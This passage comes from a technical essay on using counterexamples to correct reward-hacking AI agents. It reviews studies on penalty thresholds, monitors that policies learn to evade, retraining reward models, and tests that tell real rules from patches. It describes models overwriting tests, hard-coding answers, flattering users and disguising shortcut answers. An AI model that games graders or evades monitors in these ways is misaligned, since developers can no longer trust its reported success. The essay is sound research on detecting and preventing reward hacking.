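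Runs failed either because they reached the time limit or because training could not remove the counterexamples. None looked like the endless loop in the θ − x example. Boetius and colleagues leave to later work the question of why the repair loop ends so reliably with arbitrary counterexamples. One possible reason is that their repair software required a margin of 0.0001, but they did not test this.

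Falsifiers saved more time, but not always. On the digit network, starting with a falsifier and finishing with the verifier was the fastest method in 70% of cases, and the early-stopping verifier alone was fastest in 26%. This falsifier follows the network's gradient from ten random starting points. It sometimes found more severe violations than the verifier, so it could reduce the number of rounds as well as the time per search.

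The same falsifier generally found no counterexamples in the aircraft networks, even though all of them violated their specification. Developers who relied on it alone would have concluded that nothing was wrong. A different falsifier found counterexamples in these networks about ten times faster than the verifier, but it sometimes increased the number of rounds or slowed the final verification.

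### Grouping counterexamples for a language model

Many counterexamples differ only in details that are irrelevant to the mistake. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, tested whether grouping such counterexamples helps a language model learn. The model had to work out a hidden regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. For instance, (a\*b)\* describes any number of blocks, each made of any number of a's followed by one b. The star means repetition, so this pattern has one repetition nested inside another. Patterns with deeper nesting were harder to learn.

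The model received some labelled strings and proposed a regular expression. A program, the oracle, then compared it with the hidden expression. A computer can compare regular expressions exactly, so the oracle was a complete verifier. If the two expressions differed, the oracle returned strings that one accepted and the other rejected, and the model tried again, for up to 12 rounds.

A *clustered counterexample* represents many of these strings at once. The program converts the difference between the two patterns into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one character at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. If several characters lead from one state to the same next state, they are interchangeable at that point, so the program combines them. For example, the cluster S[0-9]#run stands for ten strings that differ only in one digit, all of which are true counterexamples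 by construction.

The full system gave the model clustered counterexamples, had it reflect on its last attempt, and asked for corrections when a pattern did not fit the examples. On the hardest group of simple patterns, it succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 3.2% for a model that received only random labelled strings (up to 3,000). On the hardest group in a second set with a richer notation, the rates were 74.1% and 38.9%. The counterexamples accounted for most of the gain, since success was 23.8% and 68.5% with clustered counterexamples but no reflection or corrections.

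To isolate the effect of clustering, Liu and colleagues ran the full system with clustered and with individual counterexamples.

| Patterns | Nested repetitions | Individual | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Simple | 2 | 47.6% | 85.7% |
| Simple | 3 | 52.4% | 76.2% |
| Richer notation | 1 | 76.2% | 81.0% |
| Richer notation | 2 | 61.1% | 77.8% |

Clustering helped in every row, but the samples are small. The largest gain was from 10 to 18 successes on 21 patterns, with one run for each. The comparison also leaves out the hardest simple patterns, those with four nested repetitions, so it doesn't show how much clustering contributed to the rise from 3.2% to 38.1%. A stronger model made a bigger difference on that group: replacing OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, used in the main experiments, with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting raised the full system's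 success from 38.1% to 85.7%.

The model's parameters never changed, and its prompt included all the accumulated counterexamples in every round. The results therefore show that a model can use counterexamples that are in its prompt. They are not evidence that training on the same counterexamples would have a lasting effect.

The model often proposed patterns that did not fit the examples it had been given, so it was not a consistent learner. The system tested each proposal against all the examples so far and allowed the model up to three attempts to correct it. Without this step, success on simple patterns with two nested repetitions fell from 18 of 21 to 14.

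For a coding agent, a cluster might be "tasks where the agent can edit the test file", with versions in several programming languages. No automaton can guarantee that the agent hacks every version, so the developer would have to run a sample from each cluster to check whether its tasks are counterexamples.

### Searching for the highest predicted reward

An earlier method looked for counterexamples where a reward model gave its highest scores. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents this method, which was meant to find reward hacking before an agent acted in its environment. The method first learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, and uses these predictions to generate episodes. A user labels each step of an episode as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model, a group of neural networks, learns to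 predict the labels.

For each new query, the method looks for an episode τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) measures how realistic the episode is, λ is the weight given to realism, and J(τ) measures how useful the user's labels would be. J has four versions. One is the total predicted reward, so the user sees the behaviour that the reward model currently scores highest. If the user disagrees, the query has exposed a false pass. The other three favour episodes with the lowest predicted reward, the most disagreement among the networks, or the greatest distance from earlier episodes.

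In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right until they reached the goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted that going farther in that direction would also be good. The first reward-maximizing queries were therefore in the far corner, where the user labelled them neutral. After a few more rounds, these queries were concentrated inside the goal, which suggests the mistake was gone.

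In this experiment, agents trained with the complete method never entered the trap, even when they started near it, while agents trained on labels for behaviour from the training environment failed 75% of the time. But performance did not suffer when Reddy and colleagues removed the reward-maximizing queries and kept the other three kinds, apparently because the other queries covered the same mistakes. In a car-racing game, removing the queries with the lowest predicted reward hurt performance most, because the car seldom left the road unless the method searched for such cases. All the users were simulated, and each result comes from three random seeds.

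Searching for unusual behaviour had its own problems. In the racing game, it produced episodes of a car standing still, because most earlier episodes showed it moving. In a digit-labelling task, such queries helped early on but made learning less efficient later. The method did best in the racing game when every query was a sequence of events possible under the learned model of the game.

Searching for high reward is less useful with a pass-or-fail grader, because honest solutions and successful hacks get the same maximum score. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem in their hacker-fixer loop by telling the attacker to pass the task without solving it.

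### Severity, diversity and cost

The repair experiments seem to favour taking whatever counterexample is quickest to find, but this depends on what a round of training costs. If every round takes about the same time, then

total time = number of rounds × (search time + training time)

Suppose quick searches take 1 minute and lead to 12 rounds, while thorough searches take 20 minutes and lead to 8. If training takes 10 minutes per round, the quick searches finish sooner, in 132 minutes rather than 240. If training takes 10 hours per round, the thorough searches finish sooner, in about 83 hours rather than 120. Training a large agent is more like the second case, so a developer can reasonably search for longer before each update. It also makes sense to collect many counterexamples per round instead of one, as Liu and colleagues did.

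The thorough search should prioritize severe hacks. No formula can measure severity for most agents, but people can usually agree that deleting a user's files is worse than hard-coding a test answer. The developer should also consider how often each hack occurs. However, a fall in the severity of new hacks is weak evidence of progress, as the θ − x example shows. The developer should keep a list of the kinds of task the search has covered and set aside part of each search for kinds that have produced no counterexamples, including tasks longer or harder than any with a known honest solution.

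Counterexamples should be diverse because a few common hacks can otherwise take up all the reviewers' time. Suppose a search returns 100 episodes, and only 2 use a particular trick. A random sample of 10 will miss that trick 81% of the time. It is better to group the episodes by how the agent cheated and review one from each group before taking a second from any. Grouping by how similar the transcripts look is less reliable, since very different transcripts may contain the same trick.

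A developer should also use more than one search method, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. When that method stops finding hacks, the developer should try another on the same agent before concluding that none are left, because a falsifier can fail as completely as the first one did on the aircraft networks.

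## Turning counterexamples into training updates

In CEGIS, each counterexample becomes a constraint on every later program, but training has no equivalent step. A developer who has confirmed a hack can penalize it, drop it from the update, train on a corrected version, add tasks similar to the one where it occurred, retrain the reward model, or give the case an adjustable weight. Each option changes the direction in which the update moves the agent's parameters, but none guarantees that the next policy will behave well on that case.

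### What penalties and dropping do to an update

Much recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times. The *advantage* of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward across the group of attempts. Some versions then divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as in the experiment with authorization policies. An update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

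In an example group of eight attempts, one solves the task honestly, three hack it and four fail. The grader gives a reward of 1 to the honest solution and to each hack, and 0 to each failure. If a monitor catches all three hacks, the developer can subtract a penalty from their rewards or leave the hacks out of the group. The table gives the resulting advantages.

| Treatment of the hacks | Honest solution | Each hack | Each honest failure |
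|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | +0.69 | +0.19 | −0.31 |
| Penalty of 1 | +0.88 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Penalty of 2 | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Dropped | +0.80 | none | −0.20 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the update still makes hacking more likely. With a penalty of 1, a hack scores the same as an honest failure, and with a penalty of 2, it scores lower. The larger penalty also gives honest failures a positive advantage. Reinforcing honest failures is better than rewarding cheating, but it doesn't help the agent learn to solve the task.

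Dropping a hack removes its contribution to the gradient, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it. The probability of hacking can still change, because all of the agent's behaviour depends on the same parameters.

### How large a penalty has to be

Most monitors miss some hacks. Let p be the probability that the monitor catches a hack, λ the penalty, and q the probability that an honest attempt succeeds. A hack then earns 1 − pλ on average and an honest attempt earns q, so hacking stops paying when

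λ > (1 − q) / p

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 1.6. The table gives the threshold for other values.

| Honest success rate q | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

The threshold rises on hard tasks because an agent that would probably fail anyway gives up little by cheating. It also rises when detection is weak because the agent then keeps the full reward for most hacks.

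The share of attempts that are hacks, h, does not affect the threshold, but it does affect the speed of learning. In the simple model used earlier for false passes, the change in the weight of hacking is proportional to

h(1 − h)(1 − pλ − q)

The last factor is negative when the penalty is above the threshold. The first two factors make the change small when the agent almost always hacks or almost never does. At h = 0.99, the push against hacking is only about 4% as strong as at h = 0.5, so a hack is much easier to correct before the agent uses it almost every time.

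False alarms put an upper limit on the penalty λ. If the monitor also flags honest attempts with probability f, honest work earns q − fλ and the threshold becomes (1 − q)/(p − f). The agent may have a third option, such as submitting an empty answer, which earns 0 and never triggers the monitor. Honest work beats that option only if λ is below q/f. A penalty can meet both conditions only if f is less than pq. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the monitor must flag fewer than 10% of honest attempts. If it flags 5%, the penalty must be between about 1.8 and 4.

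Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested several penalties on an 8-billion-parameter coding model. Their prompts permitted shortcuts because the model rarely took them otherwise, so the hacking rates don't measure how often it cheats in ordinary use. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times a monitor's score between 0 and 1. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions cheated. With λ at 2 or 10, their monitor cut this to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. With λ = 1, about 30% of passing solutions still cheated, and with λ = 0.5, 81% did.

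A penalty of 1 was not enough, even though the model could solve about 30% of problems honestly and the monitor caught nearly every shortcut. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the threshold depends on the model's success rate on that problem rather than its overall rate. On a problem that the model never solves, the threshold is 1/p, which is always at least 1. Jiang and colleagues give essentially this explanation, that with λ at 1 or below, a detected shortcut can still outrank an honest failure.

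Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on their arithmetic puzzles, with exact detection. By the formula, even the largest penalty discourages hacking only on puzzles that the model solves more than a quarter of the time. Larger penalties worked better in their experiment.

The formula treats p as constant, but Jiang and colleagues found that a policy can learn to avoid a detector built on surface features. This avoidance lowers p and raises the threshold during training.

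### Interventions on a model that overwrote its tests

The most direct comparison of penalties and dropping comes from a coding environment with a loophole that looks accidental. The grader runs a function called run_tests(), and the model, Qwen3-4B, can replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. Nobody told the model that it could do this.

The first round of experiments, in 2025, looked encouraging. Without an intervention, the trained model hacked about 79% of test problems. With perfect labels, penalizing the hacks reduced this to almost zero, and removing them from the training data, which the researchers called screening, reduced it to 0.9%. Some hacking remained because screening kept correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, and training on these reinforced the habit.

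Penalties also worked with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Jiang and colleagues cite the finding that these penalties nearly eliminated the hacking. Screening with a language-model judge failed in two of three runs.

That round also included *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that exploiting the loophole is allowed, then removes the instruction at test time. The update still reinforces hacking, but ideally the model learns to hack only when it has permission. Some models seldom hacked afterwards, while others almost always did. With only three runs per setting, none of these comparisons was very reliable.

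The follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), used ten runs per setting and reported less encouraging results. When the researchers simply penalized whatever a probe or judge flagged, most runs still ended in hacking. Dropping flagged attempts did not prevent hacking with probes and gave no benefit with judges. Light or infrequent penalties failed altogether, as we would expect from the threshold.

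When the penalty was very strong, at twice the reward for a correct solution and scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave almost entirely wrong answers. Wong and colleagues count this as a form of hacking the monitor.

They also made artificial monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. A correct solution earned 3 points, code that compiled earned another half point, and the penalty was 3 points. With a 90% accurate monitor, and the model solving around 35% of problems, they estimate that a hack earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. In the formula's units, λ = 1, p = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so the threshold is 0.81. The penalty was therefore large enough on average, but not on problems that the model never solved, where the threshold is 1.25. At the start of training, when the model solved only 20% of problems, a hack and an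 honest attempt would have earned the same on average.

The artificial monitors, even at 70% accuracy, did at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate before training. Their mistakes were random, so there was no pattern for the model to learn. A developer who chooses a monitor by its accuracy on a fixed set of episodes may therefore choose badly. Four judges scored about the same on such a set, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training.

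Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, every run on the standard dataset ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on a dataset where the model initially solved 49% of problems. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easier dataset. This fits the formula, since the advantage of hacking is proportional to 1 − q even with no penalty. Training for twice as long on the easier problems made little difference, which suggests that they prevented some of the hacking rather than only delaying it.

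Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems and a lower threshold for flagging with a stronger judge or, for probes, with screening. In a medical chat task, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the combination cut hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography task where the model received more reward for inventing facts, it cut hacking by 86 points with a judge but only 9 with a probe. None of their methods stopped hacking completely without some loss of performance.

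Khalifa and colleagues also compared penalties with prompts. A strict instruction not to change the tests stopped the hacking, but the share of puzzles the model really solved fell to zero. With a milder instruction, that share settled near 40%. Inoculation prompting nearly eliminated hacking at test time, but honest performance fell early in training and then partly recovered. With penalties, honest performance kept improving.

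Removing the cheating examples before training began worked best. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles. Filtering the examples requires a reliable check only once, on a fixed set, whereas a penalty requires one for every attempt. But filtering doesn't help with hacks that first appear during reinforcement learning.

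Another approach lets the agent learn the hack in a part of the network that the developer can later remove. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a method that confines hacking to an adapter, a small set of added parameters. In one environment, the model hacked in up to 38% of episodes before removal and in almost none afterward. Penalties and dropping got rid of the hacks that the monitor could detect but left many that it couldn't.

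### Training on better behaviour

A penalty only marks an attempt as bad, so someone has to write a better attempt before the agent can be trained on one.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes turning observed hacks into corrected training examples. In each example, the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, rewrites the step where it went wrong and continues according to the task. The developers added these examples to an earlier stage of training. They also took other measures, such as clearing caches that might contain the solution. Training on a corrected example directly raises the probability of its text, so it works even when all the agent's own attempts are hacks and a penalty would give no signal. The weakness is that the agent practises recovering only from mistakes that someone has already found and rewritten.

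A developer can also turn one counterexample into many tasks. Each variant adds a term to the average that training optimizes, which raises the total weight of that kind of case. OpenAI does something similar for malicious instructions, a different problem from reward hacking. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), models trained to attack other models generate adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning and have helped train each of the company's production models since GPT-5.2. OpenAI still describes robustness as far from solved.

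New variants help correct a reward hack only if the grader or a monitor can recognize the hack on them. Otherwise, they give the agent more opportunities to earn reward by cheating.

### Retraining the reward model

In tasks such as creative writing, the grader is often a *preference reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. A developer can retrain it to give discovered hacks low scores. Retraining changes the grader and not the agent, but it is closer to CEGIS than a penalty is, because the counterexamples go into a stored dataset that affects all later scores.

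In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tested retraining in October 2026, along with Dynalize, a method that adds penalties during training, on clinical counselling and creative writing. With the reward model alone, its scores kept rising, while response quality on separate benchmarks rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

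Dynalize works alongside the reward model:

1. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses, with labels showing which ones the reward model favoured. It looks for a bad habit that the favoured responses share and writes a penalty for it.
2. A second model checks every new response against all the active penalties.
3. The method retires a penalty when none of the sampled responses trigger it any longer.

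The reward for response y to input x is

r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σ h_j(x, y)

where r_RM is the reward model's score, h_j is 1 if the response shows habit j and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5.

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The counselling scale runs from 1 to 6 and the writing scale from 0 to 100. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have biased the result, but the gains in counselling were similar or larger with two other judges.

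Unlike CEGIS, which keeps its counterexamples, the method retires penalties. This keeps the list of penalties short, but it also removes the pressure that made the penalized habit disappear. In creative writing, the method added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, dropped it, and had to add it again at step 45.

To test retraining, Baldo and colleagues used the counselling habits that Dynalize had found. They paired about 15,000 responses that showed at least one habit with highly rated, habit-free responses to the same prompts, and added these pairs to the original training set of roughly 30,000 examples. They then trained a new reward model and used it to train the agent from the start. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

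They conclude that correcting particular biases in a reward model leaves others for the policy to exploit. The evidence supports this, because the policy's habits under the new reward model were mostly different from the earlier ones. They also argue that penalties take less work, since a developer doesn't have to retrain the reward model or restart the agent's training. The ordinary test of a reward model, how often it agrees with human preferences, did not show that the new one could still be exploited. The old model agreed 78.48% of the time and the new one 78.61%.

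In CEGIS terms, this looks more like one round of a loop that needed more rounds than a failed repair. Retraining on the counterexamples seems to have removed most of the habits they showed, and the next search found new ones. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, so we can't tell from their experiment whether further rounds would eventually leave no new habits to find.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that retraining helped more, but still only partly. They trained one model to find exploits in a reward model, then retrained the reward model on those exploits. For an 8-billion-parameter model on coding tasks, the share of gamed solutions after training fell from 56.9% to 32.3%. A separate detector, which reduced the reward for suspicious responses, lowered it to 18.4%.

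Their explanation is that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix, while the detector keeps checking throughout training. But the detector's parameters were also frozen while the agent trained. Its advantage more likely came from reading the reward model's internal activations, which differed between exploits and good responses even when their scores were the same.

### Constraints with adjustable weights

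Constrained optimization comes closest to the hard constraints of CEGIS. Boetius and Leue formulate the repair of a reinforcement learning agent as

maximize the expected return, subject to V_i(θ) ≥ 0 for every stored counterexample i

θ denotes the policy's parameters, and V_i is the lowest safety margin during the episode that starts from counterexample i. Because V_i is a minimum, one unsafe moment violates the constraint.

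Boetius and Leue replace V_i with their safety critic's prediction, which also avoids the enormous gradients that can arise when a policy acts many times in a row. They then propose standard methods for constrained problems, one of which adjusts a weight μ_i for every constraint:

- Change θ to increase the expected return plus the sum of all μ_i V_i.
- Raise μ_i if constraint i is still violated. If it is satisfied with room to spare, lower μ_i, but never below zero.

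In the earlier example with 100 tasks, removing one hack raised the total loss on the other 99 by 1.98, so training would not remove the hack until its weight exceeded 1.98. If the weight starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 after every update in which the hack persists, it passes this threshold after ten updates, and nobody has to know the threshold in advance. A fixed penalty has to be set correctly for every task from the start, even though the threshold depends on q and p, which differ between tasks.

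For an agent that acts randomly, V_i could be a limit, such as 1%, minus the measured rate of hacking on task i. Measuring that rate takes many attempts at every stored task, and hacks that the monitor misses don't count toward it. The weights also don't guarantee that the agent will satisfy the constraints. If training can't reach a policy that satisfies them all, some weights will keep growing and may damage everything else the agent does.

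### Forgetting and replay

A policy that has stopped hacking a task can start again, because later updates change the same parameters for other reasons. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models lose abilities in this way even when the set of tasks never changes. The paper cites work from 2025 that found a related pattern, in which training made single attempts more reliable but reduced the number of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts.

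One cause is that GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. Once all the attempts succeed, their rewards are equal, so the task no longer gives a training signal that would preserve the solution. The same problem arises when a hack has become rare. If the agent hacks a task 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no hack and so give no signal against it.

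This isn't the only cause of forgetting. Shen and colleagues trained fresh models to imitate successful solutions from reinforcement learning runs, either in their original order or shuffled. The models that saw them in order forgot more in all six comparisons. Forgetting also persisted when the researchers kept the tasks on which every attempt had succeeded.

To measure forgetting, they compare the success rate m(q, t) on each task q at step t with the best rate so far:

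unrecovered loss = average over tasks of [best m(q, s) for s ≤ t, minus m(q, t)]

Average performance can hide this loss, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. One remedy is replay, which keeps successful solutions and trains the agent to imitate a few of them at each step, favouring tasks on which it has recently done badly. For an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, replay reduced unrecovered loss from 17.5 to 4.5 percentage points and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. On a set of arithmetic puzzles, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 58.6%, because the model trained without replay had lost solutions it could no longer find by chance. Replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings.

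None of these experiments involved reward hacking, and replaying hacked tasks requires some care. The agent shouldn't imitate a stored hack, so the developer has to store a legitimate solution or give the agent the old task again and penalize any new hacks. If the buffer kept everything the grader accepts, it would also store false passes, and the agent would train on them.

A detector can also lose the ability to recognize exploits that have gone out of use, so Beigi and colleagues keep older exploits that it still misses and mix them with new ones.

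Hacking can also return in a more effective form. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on coding problems where they could rewrite the tests. In roughly the first ten steps, the models often tried this, but most attempts failed because their own solutions could not pass the rewritten tests. The models went back to solving the problems, but from about step 25 they began writing tests that always passed, and hacking took over. A developer who checked at step 20 would have seen the hacking fade and might have concluded it was gone.

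A regression check therefore has to rerun every stored counterexample on new versions of the agent, with several fresh attempts at each. It should compare each case's hacking rate with the lowest rate that case has reached, because comparing with the previous version can miss gradual worsening. *HarnessX* (2026) reports such a pattern in a system that repaired an agent by changing its prompts and tools. Over five rounds, the system added one reminder after another, and compliance rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. The system tested every change separately, but the conflicts built up in steps too small for those tests to detect.

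Comparing with the best earlier result can make chance variation look like forgetting. An agent that hacks a task 20% of the time will show no hacks in ten attempts about 11% of the time. Over ten such checks, the chance that at least one shows no hacks is 68%, and any later result with hacks will then look like a relapse. Before treating a case as forgotten, the developer should run more attempts with both the current version and the saved version that seemed better.

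The check should also include ordinary tasks and count honest successes, honest failures and refusals separately, so that an agent that has merely stopped trying does not pass.

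## Testing whether the agent learned the rule or a patch

After several rounds of training, an agent may no longer hack any of the stored counterexamples. It has learned the *rule* if it behaves well in every case the intended task covers, and a *patch* if it behaves well only in cases that resemble the counterexamples.

Suppose a coding agent had to repair a date parser, and instead deleted the failing test in a file called test_dates.py. The developer penalized this, and the agent now repairs the parser. It may have learned not to tamper with whatever checks its work. But it may only have learned to leave files with that name alone, or to avoid deleting files when the prompt looks like a training prompt. The developer can't use the stored task to find out which, because all three lessons produce the same good behaviour on it.

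We can put this in terms of odds. Bayes' rule gives

odds of rule to patch after a test = odds before × P(result | rule) / P(result | patch)

Training on a counterexample continues until the agent passes it, so the agent is almost certain to pass whether it learned the rule or a patch, and a pass barely changes the odds that it learned the rule. A test is informative only if the probability of passing differs between the two cases. If an agent that learned the rule would behave well in 95% of attempts at some new task, and one that learned a patch would do so in 30%, then one good attempt multiplies the odds by about 3 and one hack divides them by 14.

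CEGIS has the same difficulty during the loop. In the earlier example, a three-bit program that accepts only 100 and 111 fits both counterexamples. A complete verifier resolves the difficulty by checking all the other inputs. Without a complete verifier, the developer has to choose inputs on which a patch would probably fail.

### Changing a case without changing the task

A simple way to find such inputs is to change details of a stored counterexample that don't affect the intended task. The developer could rename test_dates.py, translate the project into another programming language, or reword the instructions. If the agent learned the rule, it should behave as well as before, but if it learned a patch, it should start hacking again when the change removes whatever the patch depends on.

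The changed task must still have an honest solution, which the developer can check by making the same change to a reference solution and running it. The task must also still offer a way to cheat, because otherwise a low hacking rate doesn't show that the agent learned the rule. The best way to check for this is to run an earlier version of the agent that never received the correction and see whether it hacks the changed task too.

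*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The solver has to find a short logical rule that explains the labels. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The answer "train0 goes east" also labels both trains correctly, but it is useless for any other train, like the function with hard-coded prime numbers.

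A grader that only compares labels accepts both answers. To separate them, Helff and colleagues use *isomorphic perturbation testing*, which has three steps:

1. Run the model's answer on the original puzzle and check the labels.
2. Give every train and car a new name, so that train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, but keep the colours, other attributes and labels as they were.
3. Run the same answer on the renamed puzzle. If it passed before and fails now, count it as a shortcut.

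The answer about red cars passes both times, but the answer about train0 fails the second time because the renamed puzzle contains no train0. The method needs only the model's output, so it works on models whose parameters and reasoning are secret. It also avoids random variation between runs, because the model answers once and the grader checks that answer twice. Testing an agent's actions usually requires running the agent again on the changed task, so chance can account for some of any difference in the results.

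### How often models listed the labels

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The table gives results for seven of the configurations that Helff and colleagues tested. An answer counts as a valid rule if it passes on the renamed puzzle.

| Model | Valid rules, hardest 250 puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 puzzles | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
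| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |

(The paper's text gives 84 shortcuts for GPT-5 mini at high effort, although its counts by difficulty add up to 83.)

With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more valid rules and more shortcuts. On the hardest puzzles at high effort, it produced about 110 valid rules and 59 shortcuts, so roughly a third of the answers that a label-only grader would accept were shortcuts. Shortcuts were rare on easy puzzles for every model. The models produced 40 shortcuts on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest, though GPT-5 nano alone accounts for about three quarters of them. An agent gives up little by cheating on a task it would probably fail anyway, so a test for patches should include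 hard tasks.

Some of the lists were disguised. GPT-5 once wrote an answer in the form of a general rule, but its condition was that a train have one of several individually named cars. A person skimming the answer might take it for a real rule, but renaming the cars exposes it as a list.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because models that they believe had no such training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never produced one. The comparison is weaker because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts either. Olmo 3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer, produced 13.

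Their training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, changing only the grader. One copy earned its reward on the original puzzles and the other on renamed ones, and they tracked each copy's scores on both versions.

When the original puzzles were the reward, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. When the renamed puzzles were the reward, the gap stayed close to zero throughout. The grader is the likely cause, since nothing else differed between the runs, but this is only one pair of runs on one kind of task.

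Because the shortcut emerged late, a developer monitoring training who ran the renaming test at step 200 would have found almost no sign of it, and the model would have learned it soon afterwards.

### Why renaming removes only one kind of patch

The second copy did not necessarily learn the rules that the designers had in mind, because renaming the trains and cars can change the verdict only on answers that mention them by name. Any other answer labels trains using only the attributes of the cars and which cars belong to which train. Renaming changes neither, so the answer gets the same verdict on both versions of the puzzle.

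This allows many other patches. Suppose two eastbound trains have red cars, one carrying coal and the other timber, and the westbound trains have blue cars. A model could answer that a train goes east if it has a red car with coal or a red car with timber. This answer lists the examples by description instead of by name, so it passes on the renamed puzzle. Testing it on a new train with a red car full of grain would expose the patch.

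The same applies to the coding agent. Renaming test_dates.py exposes an agent that has only learned to avoid that filename. It doesn't expose one that has learned to leave all test files alone but still edits the settings file that determines which tests run. Each change to a task tests only for patches that depend on what was changed.

A change also loses most of its value as a test once it becomes part of the reward. The second copy of the Olmo model trained directly on renamed puzzles, so its success on them has the same weakness as success on stored counterexamples. To find out what else it learned, a tester would need a change not used in training, such as new trains with new combinations of cargo and colour.

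### When correction carries over to other tasks

A more demanding test uses a kind of hack that training never penalized. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model with penalties in their arithmetic environment, where hacks involved changing files. They then tested it on ordinary programming problems, where the usual hack was to hard-code the visible tests.

Larger penalties in the arithmetic environment led to less hacking on these problems. Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that hacked fell from 0.38 with no penalty to 0.15 with the largest penalty. On LeetCodeDataset, a harder collection, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. A patch that only protected the files in the arithmetic puzzles would not have had this effect.

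To judge how much of the correction carried over, we also need the hacking rate before the model learned to hack. Let h₀ be that rate on the new tasks, h₁ the rate of the uncorrected agent, and h₂ the rate of the corrected one. The share of the added hacking that the correction removes is

transfer = (h₁ − h₂) / (h₁ − h₀)

A value of 1 means the agent hacks the new tasks no more than it did originally, and 0 means the correction made no difference on them. On HumanEval the original rate was 0.03, so transfer was (0.38 − 0.15) / (0.38 − 0.03), or about 66%. On the arithmetic puzzles, penalties cut hacking from 96% to less than 20%, which is at least 79% by the same measure. Most of the benefit carried over to HumanEval, but the model still hacked it about five times as often as before training.

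The evidence is limited because it comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and relies on the same imperfect model judge as the other results on programming problems.

The penalty was also in place from the start of reinforcement learning, when the model hardly ever hacked. It kept hacking from becoming common, whereas a counterexample loop has to correct an agent that already hacks. A closer test would be to take the model that hacked 38% of the time, train it further with penalties on arithmetic puzzles, and then measure hacking on HumanEval again.

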